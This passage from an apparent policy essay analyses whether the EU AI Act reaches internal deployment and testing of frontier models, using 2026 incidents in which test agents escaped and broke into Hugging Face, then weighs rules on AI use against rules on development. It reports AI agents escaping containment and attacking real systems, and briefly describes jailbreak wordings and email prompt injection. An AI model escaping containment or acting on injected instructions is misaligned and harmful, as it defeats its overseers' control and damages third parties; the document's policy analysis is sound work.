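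He also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but excluded those containing general-purpose models, it would apply to the weaker tools in a laboratory but not to the stronger ones.

A developer's lawyer would begin with the text. The drafters defined "putting into service" and, in a sentence that covers both systems and models, used the term only for systems. Pistillo suggests they may have seen no need to use it for models. They may equally have meant to leave models out, in which case his argument from consequences is more a criticism of the Act than an interpretation of it.

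A critic could also object to his use of Recital 97 to extend the market trigger. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he rejects a generous reading of Recital 109, on research, because a recital cannot override an article, and the same reasoning could apply to Recital 97. He would presumably answer that he is only interpreting the definition of placing on the market, and he cites a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed recitals to help interpret a rule.

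The passage on purely internal processes is harder for him to account for, and he addresses it only in a footnote. The law firm Weil reads it to mean that the Act generally does not apply when a company uses a general-purpose model only internally, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights. This seems the more cautious reading of the recital as a whole, because it gives both passages an effect.

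Even on Weil's reading, many internal deployments might fall under the Act. A company whose models write most of its production code would find it hard to argue that they are inessential to its products. The answer is less certain for models that automate AI research, since the developer could argue that its engineers would build the next product anyway, only later. A model that ranks the company's own job applicants affects their rights. A model that staff examine for a month and then delete probably isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect anyone's rights.

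All these arguments also depend on a link with Europe. A developer could keep both the model and its output inside its American offices, and Pistillo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strictly courts will read "in the Union". For a company with no plans to sell the model in Europe, keeping both in America may be the simplest way to stay outside the Act.

### Scientific research and product research

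Even if the Act covers internal deployment, Article 2(6) might exempt a model that does research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow. The phrases "specifically developed" and "sole purpose" suggest a model built and used only for science. A general-purpose model that also drafts emails and writes product code does not fit that description well. Recital 25 confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act when people use them for research. It also mentions "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, and the Act exempts product-oriented work only until the system or model goes on the market or into service.

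The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. Product-oriented research helps develop a product or the substance itself, and may run in a pilot plant or at full production scale.

In AI, this test would treat research on "model organisms" as scientific. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, in order to study it. Training small models to find out how their internal computations produce their answers would also be scientific. Finding a better way to train a commercial model, or to use its chips more efficiently, would be product-oriented. Most automated AI research at the large companies is meant to produce better models, so under this test it would not be exempt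 once staff were using the system.

Pistillo acknowledges that the chemical analogy has limits. A tonne has no obvious equivalent in computing, and some clearly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of his memorandum, accepts that the Commission may prefer a definition that includes research on that scale. EU data-protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court borrowed that description, a developer could present much of its capability research as science, although it would still have to show that science was the "sole" purpose.

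Purpose alone is not reliable either, because a discovery made for one purpose can later be used for another. A system might develop a new learning method as pure theory, and a year later its developer might build the next commercial model on it. A drafter who wants a research exemption would do better to define it by conditions that an inspector can check at the time, such as the model's isolation from outside networks and a ban on using its results in products.

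OpenAI's unreleased research prototype shows the difficulty. The July test measured a skill, which looks like science, but EU guidance on REACH treats conditions as controlled only if procedures are in place to minimise or control exposure. It is doubtful that a test environment from which agents could access the internet would meet that standard. Applying the standard to AI is an argument by analogy that no authority has adopted, but it would tie the exemption to good containment.

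### When a model escapes during a test

The Commission has taken a different line on the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Summarizing that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. Punto Informatico gives the same statement in Italian. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, takes a similar position on the record in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, maintaining that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control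 affects the European market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said it was a bit of a stretch to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, also think that it does not apply to research, development or testing, and they want to close the gap. Both sides have a stake in the question, since the Commission is defending its own powers and the four members are campaigning for new legislation. Benifei's narrower reading is still awkward for the Commission because he helped to write the Act.

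The Commission has not published its legal reasoning. Of the arguments it could make, the one that treats an escape as "putting into service" looks the least promising, because the definition requires someone to supply the system for its intended purpose, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face.

The Act might also apply because the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, in which the provider gathers data to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent loose on the internet is in real-world conditions, but an accident does not fit that description well.

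A third argument, probably the strongest, concerns models already on the market. If a provider's duties last for a model's whole life cycle, they should include the risks of testing it further. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would fit this argument. It would work best for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells but which played the smaller part in the attack. It might also cover the research prototype, but only if the prototype came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale, because the Commission treats later development as part of one life cycle.

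Whatever its basis, the official's rule is odd because it would not hold a developer responsible for a badly sealed test until the model escaped, and then only if the consequences reached the EU market. An agent that escaped in the same way but damaged only Australian systems would not meet that condition. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But biosafety rules require laboratories to contain dangerous viruses, and by the Commission's account the Act doesn't require containment during testing. The prospect of a fine might still encourage developers to take precautions, much as liability does.

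The investigations have moved slowly from informal contact towards enforcement. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). At the end of August the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures. In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One of the questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

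On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give her officials an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, which limits how much any reporting duty can achieve.

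In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the Act. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover. The company could challenge the decision in the EU courts, which would then have to decide where the boundary lies.

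### One model at five stages

Suppose an American company with an office in Dublin trains a new general-purpose model, capable enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties, and intends to sell it worldwide. The table shows what the Act's model chapter requires at each stage.

| Stage | Does the Act apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Not at all at the time, apart from a possible duty to notify the Commission | Article 2(8) exempts development. If the company later sells the model in the Union, its duties reach back to this stage. |
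| Sealed test | Not at all while the model stays inside | Article 2(8) exempts testing, and the Commission agrees. If the model escapes and affects the EU market, the Act arguably applies. |
| Use by staff, including in Dublin | Arguably | Pistillo would treat the model as on the market once it is part of a working system. Weil's reading requires that it be essential to a product or service, or affect people's rights. |
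| Access for selected partners in the Union | Clearly, if they receive it for use in the course of business, even free of charge; arguably, if they only look for faults | Supply need not be public or paid, but handing over a prototype for testing may not count. |
| Public sale in the Union | Clearly | The company has placed the model on the market. |

The model may be equally capable in all five rows. If the company cancelled the sale after its staff had used the model for a year, the duty to have assessed it during training might never arise, even though they could keep using it. Whether the Act applied would then depend entirely on the disputed answer in the third row.

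### China's narrower rule

The text of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, defines where the law begins to apply. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there.

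The five questions show how much the Measures resemble the EU's model chapter, and where they differ. The Measures cover a service and begin to apply when the provider offers it to the public, whatever purpose the provider states. The duties then also cover how the service was developed. Providers must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have a legal basis for using personal information, and set clear rules for the people who label the data. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. A Chinese developer preparing a public chatbot therefore has to consider the law while collecting data.

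The difference is in the middle rows of the table. The Chinese Measures do not cover a model that only staff use, whether or not it is essential to a product. They often would not cover access for a few selected partners either, since those partners are not the public. Other laws, including those on network security, could still apply if an internal agent broke into someone's computers. Because the Measures apply only to public use, a company can easily tell whether they cover it, but the regulator cannot use them to question what happens inside a laboratory.

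An EU legislator who wanted the opposite result could get it with small changes. They could add "or putting into service" to Article 2(1) for general-purpose models, which already appears there for systems, and end the research exclusion in Article 3(63) once staff begin to use the model for ordinary work. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. None of these changes would cover training or a sealed test. To cover those, a law would have to apply before the model is used.

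## Deciding whether rules on use are enough

A legislature that finds a gap in the rules that apply before release does not have to fill it. Many engineers, investors and legal scholars would regulate how AI is used rather than how it is developed, and several governments have tried to do so. The arguments for this approach are separate, so a drafter who rejects one may still accept another.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who created the fastai training software, distinguished developing a model from using it. Development is training the model, and usage begins when someone makes it part of a system that can do something. A model on its own is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others. Howard argued that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity, because the model can't hurt anyone until someone uses it, and that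 the law should apply to high-risk applications such as medicine.

By this definition, however, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in use, because OpenAI had connected the models to tools and a network, although only for a test. The incident therefore doesn't refute Howard's premise, but a law consistent with that premise would have to cover a developer's own tests and internal work. Supporters of rules on use seldom ask for that. They usually have hospitals, courts, banks and employers in mind, so the practical question is whether rules for these kinds of users are enough.

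### Hammers and internet protocols

The historical argument for relying on rules on use is that governments have long regulated what people do with a technology, not how it is made. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not separately regulate how manufacturers make hammers. In the 1990s Congress promoted the internet without burdening TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data, or the protocols behind websites and email. Developers built on these protocols freely and were held responsible for any laws they broke.

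Perault was writing for a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI startups. Rules on development would raise those companies' costs, so the firm has a financial interest in his conclusion. This gives readers a reason to check his argument, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

The history is broadly right, and it explains why a legislature should need a good reason before regulating how people write software. But email is a weaker example than Perault suggests, because the designers of its protocol did not make it verify who sent a message, and forged emails have harmed other people ever since.

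*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives several reasons why frontier models differ from earlier tools, although Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, is not naturally inclined to favour regulation. Developers intend these models to match human intellectual abilities, including those that hackers and fraudsters use. Anyone can copy software without limit, so harmful activity can grow faster than society's defences. Capabilities also become cheaper quickly, by roughly a factor of ten within a year on his estimate, and researchers do not fully understand how the models work or how to control them.

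The hammer analogy works best for harm that a person has to intend and put effort into each time. It is weakest for an agent that chooses its own steps, because there may be no person who chose the harmful step. Even a16z does not apply the analogy strictly. Its proposals in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* include a national standard for model transparency as well as punishment for harmful uses.

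### What a developer can foresee

Howard returned to the subject when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an early version would have required developers of powerful models, and those who supply the computing power to train them, to put safeguards in place against critical harms. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) objected that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a word processor, cannot rule out harmful uses. He argued that if the law held such makers liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would dare to make general-purpose tools. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng similarly thought it practically impossible for a developer to ensure that nobody would ever use its model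 to cause, say, $500 million in damage.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose writers included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, starts from much the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes an "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computation, but some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly. Other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Abilities also emerge after release. Users found, for example, that models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step, and firms can add tools or further training. No tester can try every task. If nobody knows in advance what a model can do or who will discover it, rules for a few safety-critical sectors may apply to the wrong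 people.

The group's second difficulty, the "deployment safety problem", is that safeguards are unreliable even against known dangers. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker may not need access to the model. If an AI assistant reads someone's email, the attacker can send a message with hidden instructions telling the assistant to forward that person's private data.

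Both sides agree that developers cannot foresee everything. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that developers should test models thoroughly before releasing them. Howard calls this a non sequitur, because no amount of testing can establish that a general-purpose model is safe. He is right about that, but a test can still find a particular danger. If a developer learns that its model can carry out cyberattacks unaided, it can act on that finding even if other dangers remain hidden.

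Howard's argument therefore rules out a duty to prevent all misuse, but not a duty to take reasonable care. California's legislators made roughly this change in August 2024, when they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in the bill. The new standard was still vague, because developers had to guess what a court would consider reasonable in a field with few settled practices.

### Safety and context

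The text of a phishing email is usually ordinary. It might remind an employee of a deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never receives. So the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) makes the most careful case against safety rules for models. It argues that harmful and harmless requests can look the same, because the harm depends on how the output is used. Its main example is phishing, where a request for a fraudulent email can look like a request for a marketing email. The two computer scientists find the same pattern in biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern bioengineering in general, and in disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for an accurate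 news summary and add the misleading context later. They would place the main defences where attackers use the model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which security companies have been improving for a couple of decades.

Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this, writing that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that its developer cannot see. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some precautions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, so a blanket rule against either kind is unhelpful.

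Narayanan and Kapoor's claim mainly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for child sexual abuse material and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised, because these are a problem whatever the user does with them. The break-ins of 2026 were not misuse in their sense, since nobody had asked the models to attack a real company.

It also helps to separate safety from capability. A tester can measure a capability before release, such as whether a model can find unknown flaws in a web browser, because it depends mostly on the model and its tools. Whether the model makes the public less safe depends on who has it and what defences exist. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to measure such capabilities. In their view, people can always misuse a model, so tests can't settle whether it is safe from misuse, but they can warn defenders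 about what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead the tests, because a developer that built the best possible hacking tool from its model would then have to admit that it was releasing something dangerous.

That amounts to an argument for a modest rule on development, since a warning is most useful before the public gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In the order, signed in June, President Trump asked developers to give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to distribute software patches. The scheme is voluntary, but it follows Narayanan and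 Kapoor's reasoning, because a patch is a defence outside the model and defenders need time to apply it.

In 2024 they reported that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but the same discovery makes that finding out of date. Their method compares each kind of misuse with what attackers can already do by other means, so using it would mean reassessing the risk as models improve.

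### Ten thousand frauds in a day

Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Perault argues that existing laws on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and competition already cover most of the harms people fear from AI, and that governments should focus on enforcing them. Prosecutors may need technical training, and agencies may need better ways to share information, but neither requires a law on how developers build models.

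Ball agrees that punishing illegal uses after they occur is the basis of sound governance for any technology, and he expects it to remain the main way of policing AI, but he doubts that it is enough. If AI agents committed 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to respond to each case under rules on use, while the developer might face no consequences. If the police could resolve 100 cases a day, that one day's frauds would take them 100 days. Ball also thinks it unjust for taxpayers to bear the whole cost of harm that a developer could have reduced.

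A company that runs the model on its own servers is much better placed than the police to stop misuse. It may see thousands of similar requests from linked accounts, and it might stop them all with a single change to its safeguards.

The example is hypothetical, and it does not support a full set of rules on development. It shows that the law should place some duties on developers, but the most useful duty here, watching for misuse, applies after release. Narayanan and Kapoor propose a similar duty, which would require anyone who hosts a model for others to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, because an analyst can judge an account's whole history more easily than a model can judge a single request. A law could impose this without regulating training. Ball does not want more lawsuits, and would protect developers from injury claims over their customers' misuse if they joined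 a private oversight scheme.

Existing law works reasonably well when harms are few, the culprit can be traced and money can make up for the loss. It works badly for a catastrophe, because no court can make a company or a criminal pay more than they have. A firm worth $1 billion has little more to fear from a $50 billion judgment than from a $1 billion one. The case for acting earlier therefore depends on how likely such catastrophes are, which the fraud example cannot show.

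### When anyone can run the model

A company can watch for misuse only if it can see users' requests. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records, suspend a customer and fix a safeguard overnight. An open-weight release removes these controls, because users no longer send their requests to the developer. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, often with very little computing power, as Ball notes. The developer cannot recall copies that users have downloaded.

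Anderljung and colleagues call the spread of capabilities the "proliferation problem", and their examples show how quickly capabilities can spread. In February 2023 Meta announced its language model LLaMA and offered the parameters to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the parameters on several websites, against Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then adapted LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, using sample answers from an OpenAI model. They took their version offline because of concerns about its cost and safety, but left the code and instructions for reproducing it publicly available.

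Once people can download a model, a rule on use can only be enforced against one user at a time. The police have to identify someone who never opened an account, often after the harm is done, and that person may be in a country that will not cooperate. Convicting one person does not stop others who have the same file from misusing it.

Engler (2022), then at the Brookings Institution, argued for rules on use in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*. He wanted developers to hand over their models to firms that used them in hiring, medicine and other sensitive fields, so that those firms could test the models thoroughly and take full responsibility for the results. He admitted that his plan wouldn't stop private users from making deepfakes or harassing people, and would probably make such harms slightly worse. He didn't think rules on models could prevent them either, and looked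 to content moderation by online platforms instead.

Howard goes further and argues that controlling the spread of models is futile, because thieves can copy a model's parameters and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a new one. He would prefer to let everyone have the best models, so that many more experts could work on defence, and to protect the places where an attack could do harm. If someone could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, for example, the government could secure the printers. That would be a large job, but smaller and less invasive than policing the world's computers.

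Securing printers would work against the misuse of stolen and foreign models as well as domestic ones, which no rule on a country's own developers can do. It helps less where there is no equipment to secure, as with fraud, which takes only a phone and a list of names.

Once a model is published, the law can no longer deal with one identifiable party. A legislature that wants to set conditions for releasing a particular capability has to set them by then, and the developer has to run the tests before publishing. Such conditions can restrict open models, which allow academic research that would otherwise be impractical and which Anderljung and colleagues consider an important public good. Ball judged in April 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change with later models. The conditions also become much less effective once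 a developer abroad publishes an equally capable model.

### Who bears the cost

A fixed compliance cost of $1 million is a tenth of a $10 million budget and a thousandth of a $1 billion one. Perault and Howard warn that rules on models would therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Howard added in 2023 that many of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* had connections to OpenAI and Google. Ball also worries about companies shaping their own rules, but observes that in recent decades big technology firms have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors.

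Lawmakers could respond by exempting small developers. Utah's proposed HB 286 put its heaviest duties on developers that earned at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But an exemption has to be updated as the technology changes. Ball warns that a fixed threshold based on today's frontier will eventually cover much smaller firms as the same capabilities become cheaper.

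Rules on use are not necessarily cheaper, either. Many require every organisation that uses AI for certain decisions to assess the risks beforehand. A rule on AI in hiring may therefore apply to thousands of employers, whereas a frontier rule may apply to a handful of wealthy companies. Ball gives Colorado's 2024 AI Act as an example of a law requiring such assessments, and argues that these laws create paperwork across the whole economy without settling what counts as responsible use. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026 with a lighter one based on notices, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

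Howard's deeper concern is that if outsiders may use only a restricted service, power will concentrate in the few people with the full model. They will have a far more capable tool than their customers, their competitors or the government that regulates them, and they can use it to build the next model faster. This argument is awkward for supporters of rules on use, because the advantage comes from a company's internal use of its own model, which rules for hospitals and employers do not cover. Howard proposes publishing the models, but that brings back the problem of untraceable users.

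The cost argument is a good reason to exempt small firms and keep duties simple, but it does not show that the largest developers should have no duties.

### Burdening some systems and missing others

Unlike either camp, Leicht thinks product-style rules would hold back useful AI and still miss some of the worst dangers, including loss of control during internal deployment.

The burden comes from judging each harm separately. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children also help it instruct criminals, so a restriction aimed at criminals may make it a worse tutor. Leicht argues that product regulation has no method for weighing such harms against the benefits, and that liability law gives a developer no credit for the people its system has helped. He expects restrictions to accumulate because specialists in fraud, biosecurity and employment will each ask for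 rules against the harm they know, while hardly anyone will lobby for benefits spread across every field. He finds the EU AI Act confusing because it can stack general, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements on the same system.

A developer under intense competitive pressure may release an unsafe model and accept the penalty. Some effects also build up across many products. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, as many people believe, no regulator could have prevented it by assessing a single phone or app. An autonomous agent that has vague instructions or works for many people at once also has no obvious user to hold responsible.

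Leicht overstates the point about liability. It holds for strict liability, but a court hearing a negligence claim can consider the downsides of a precaution, including lost usefulness. His account of the burden the Act imposes is also partly a forecast, because its main high-risk rules do not apply yet.

A legislature could close the gap he sees in internal deployment more easily than he implies, by broadening the Act's coverage of companies' own use of AI. But extending product rules to every internal system would also extend the paperwork he objects to. He would instead aim policy at "inputs", meaning the companies that build models and those who control data and computing power. He accepts that this would allow some scams, job losses and other preventable harms. Legislators who have to face the victims may find that difficult. Keeping ordinary fraud law alongside rules for developers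 would be consistent with his argument.

### Governments that began with rules on use

The British government adopted this view in a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government proposed to regulate uses of AI, not the technology, and asked existing regulators to apply five general principles in their own fields without a new statute. By the end of that year it had set up an institute to test frontier models. In February 2024 it accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems would probably need binding requirements eventually. The Labour government elected that July promised legislation for the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill.

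In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the risk lay in applications of AI and not in the technology. They wanted developers of general-purpose models to follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Two startups building such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules. The negotiators agreed on binding duties in December anyway, and all three governments endorsed the final text in February 2024.

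Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting. But he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and he refused to wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

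None of these governments stayed with rules on use alone. That doesn't prove the original view was wrong, since governments also respond to public alarm and to what their neighbours do, and some of their later measures were fairly light. Britain's testing remained voluntary, and SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. Still, even governments that had first relied on sector regulators came to want information that only developers had.

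### Leaving development to Congress

SB 53 made an argument about who should regulate AI development more important. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), also writing for a16z, argue that the US Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress, while states may police harmful uses within their borders. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from excessively burdening interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. In their view, inaction by Congress does not entitle states to regulate the national market themselves.

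There is a practical case for this division. A model trained in one state serves customers in all fifty, and the most serious risks cross state borders. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says conflicting state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The constitutional case is less certain. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. A state may therefore sometimes set conditions on how producers elsewhere make the goods sold there. California also has several of the largest AI developers within its borders.

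The Trump administration has largely sided with a16z. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect children and consumers, but could not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The framework also advises Congress against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. If Congress had followed both recommendations, neither the states nor a new federal agency would have regulated AI development.

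Congress has not yet adopted the idea. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Meanwhile, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that HB 286 was "unfixable", and the bill later died there.

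By early December 2026 no federal statute overrode the state laws, and the proposals before Congress had moved toward leaving them in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills on frontier AI, none of which would displace stronger state laws. In November the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern uses of AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, accepts much of that division but objects to stopping the states from acting before Congress does. He told the same panel as Schruers that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

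The administration has taken some action on development. On 29 September it signed an accord with six companies, which promised internal controls on their models during both training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But the accord is voluntary, and the president called the approach "self-policing".

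The argument for federal control is therefore about which government should regulate development, and gives no reason to leave it unregulated. The argument is strongest once Congress has passed its own law. A federal drafter who wants a single national rule can avoid a gap in regulation by letting state duties on developers lapse only when the equivalent federal duties take effect.

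## Estimating whether rules on use change what gets developed

A company that expects to pay damages for a capability, or to lose customers because of it, has a reason not to build it. If AI developers plan this far ahead, rules on use already influence what they build, and a legislature may not need separate rules on development. According to the central argument, limits on sales do affect research, but too weakly to prevent dangerous capabilities. That is a claim about the size of an effect, and economists have measured similar effects in other industries.

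### How a rule on use could reach a training run

Suppose a legislature makes hospitals pay when an AI system's bad advice harms a patient. Hospitals choose AI systems more carefully, and the firms that sell them software look for a safer model to build on. The developer of the underlying model notices what these firms will pay for, or fears being sued itself, and plans its next training run accordingly.

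A rule on use can change what gets developed only if developers expect it to be in force by the time a new model goes on sale. When the EU postponed its main high-risk rules to December 2027, it gave developers a reason to doubt the next deadline.

The market also has to be large. Leaving a small market may cost a developer less than changing a model that it sells everywhere.

Someone must also be able to trace the harm to the developer, and the law must hold the developer responsible. A fraud victim rarely knows which model wrote the message. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

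The last condition is that the developer's gain from the capability comes mainly from selling it. Suppose that adding a capability to the next model would cost $200 million, and the developer expects it to earn $300 million in a market that a new rule would close and $100 million elsewhere. The developer would build it without the rule, but not if the rule cut the expected earnings from $400 million to $100 million. If the capability would also save the developer $150 million in its own work, however, the total gain under the rule would be $250 million, and the developer would still build it. Automated AI research is the clearest case of a capability that is valuable for the developer's own work.

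The first three conditions depend partly on how a legislature writes the rule, so better drafting can improve them. A legislature can do much less about the fourth through a rule on use.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Even if a rule influences developers, it may not push them in the intended direction. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study what happens when one firm (the generalist) builds a general-purpose model and another (the domain specialist) adapts it for a particular field. Each firm chooses how much to invest in the product's performance and safety.

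The moves come in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer brings the model to some level of performance and safety, or drops out.
3. The specialist improves it further and takes it to market, or drops out. If either firm drops out, neither earns anything.
4. The two firms share the revenue, which is higher for a better and safer product.

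Each firm knows how the other will respond to its choice. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost.

A version with safety alone can be solved by hand. Let *d* be the safety that the developer supplies and *s* the safety of the finished product. If the firms split the revenue equally and every other constant is 1, the developer's profit is *s*/2 − *d*², and the specialist's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *d*)². Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, so the finished product's safety is 0.50.

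Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The rule still makes the product less safe, because the developer can now supply no safety at all, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.40 alone. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it does not drop out. The developer earns 0.20 instead of about 0.19.

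| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| At least 0.40 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| At least 0.60 from the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| At least 1.00 from the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| At least 0.40 from the developer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
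| At least 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, the rule on the specialist backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing no safety work. Above 0.50, the product becomes safer than it was without a rule, although just above that level the specialist does nearly all the safety work.

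The row for a minimum of 1.00 supports the objection to the central argument. The specialist could meet that standard alone only at a loss and would drop out, so the developer has to help. The developer then adds more safety than it would without any rule, even though the rule does not apply to it. A strict rule on use can therefore influence a developer through a customer that would otherwise leave.

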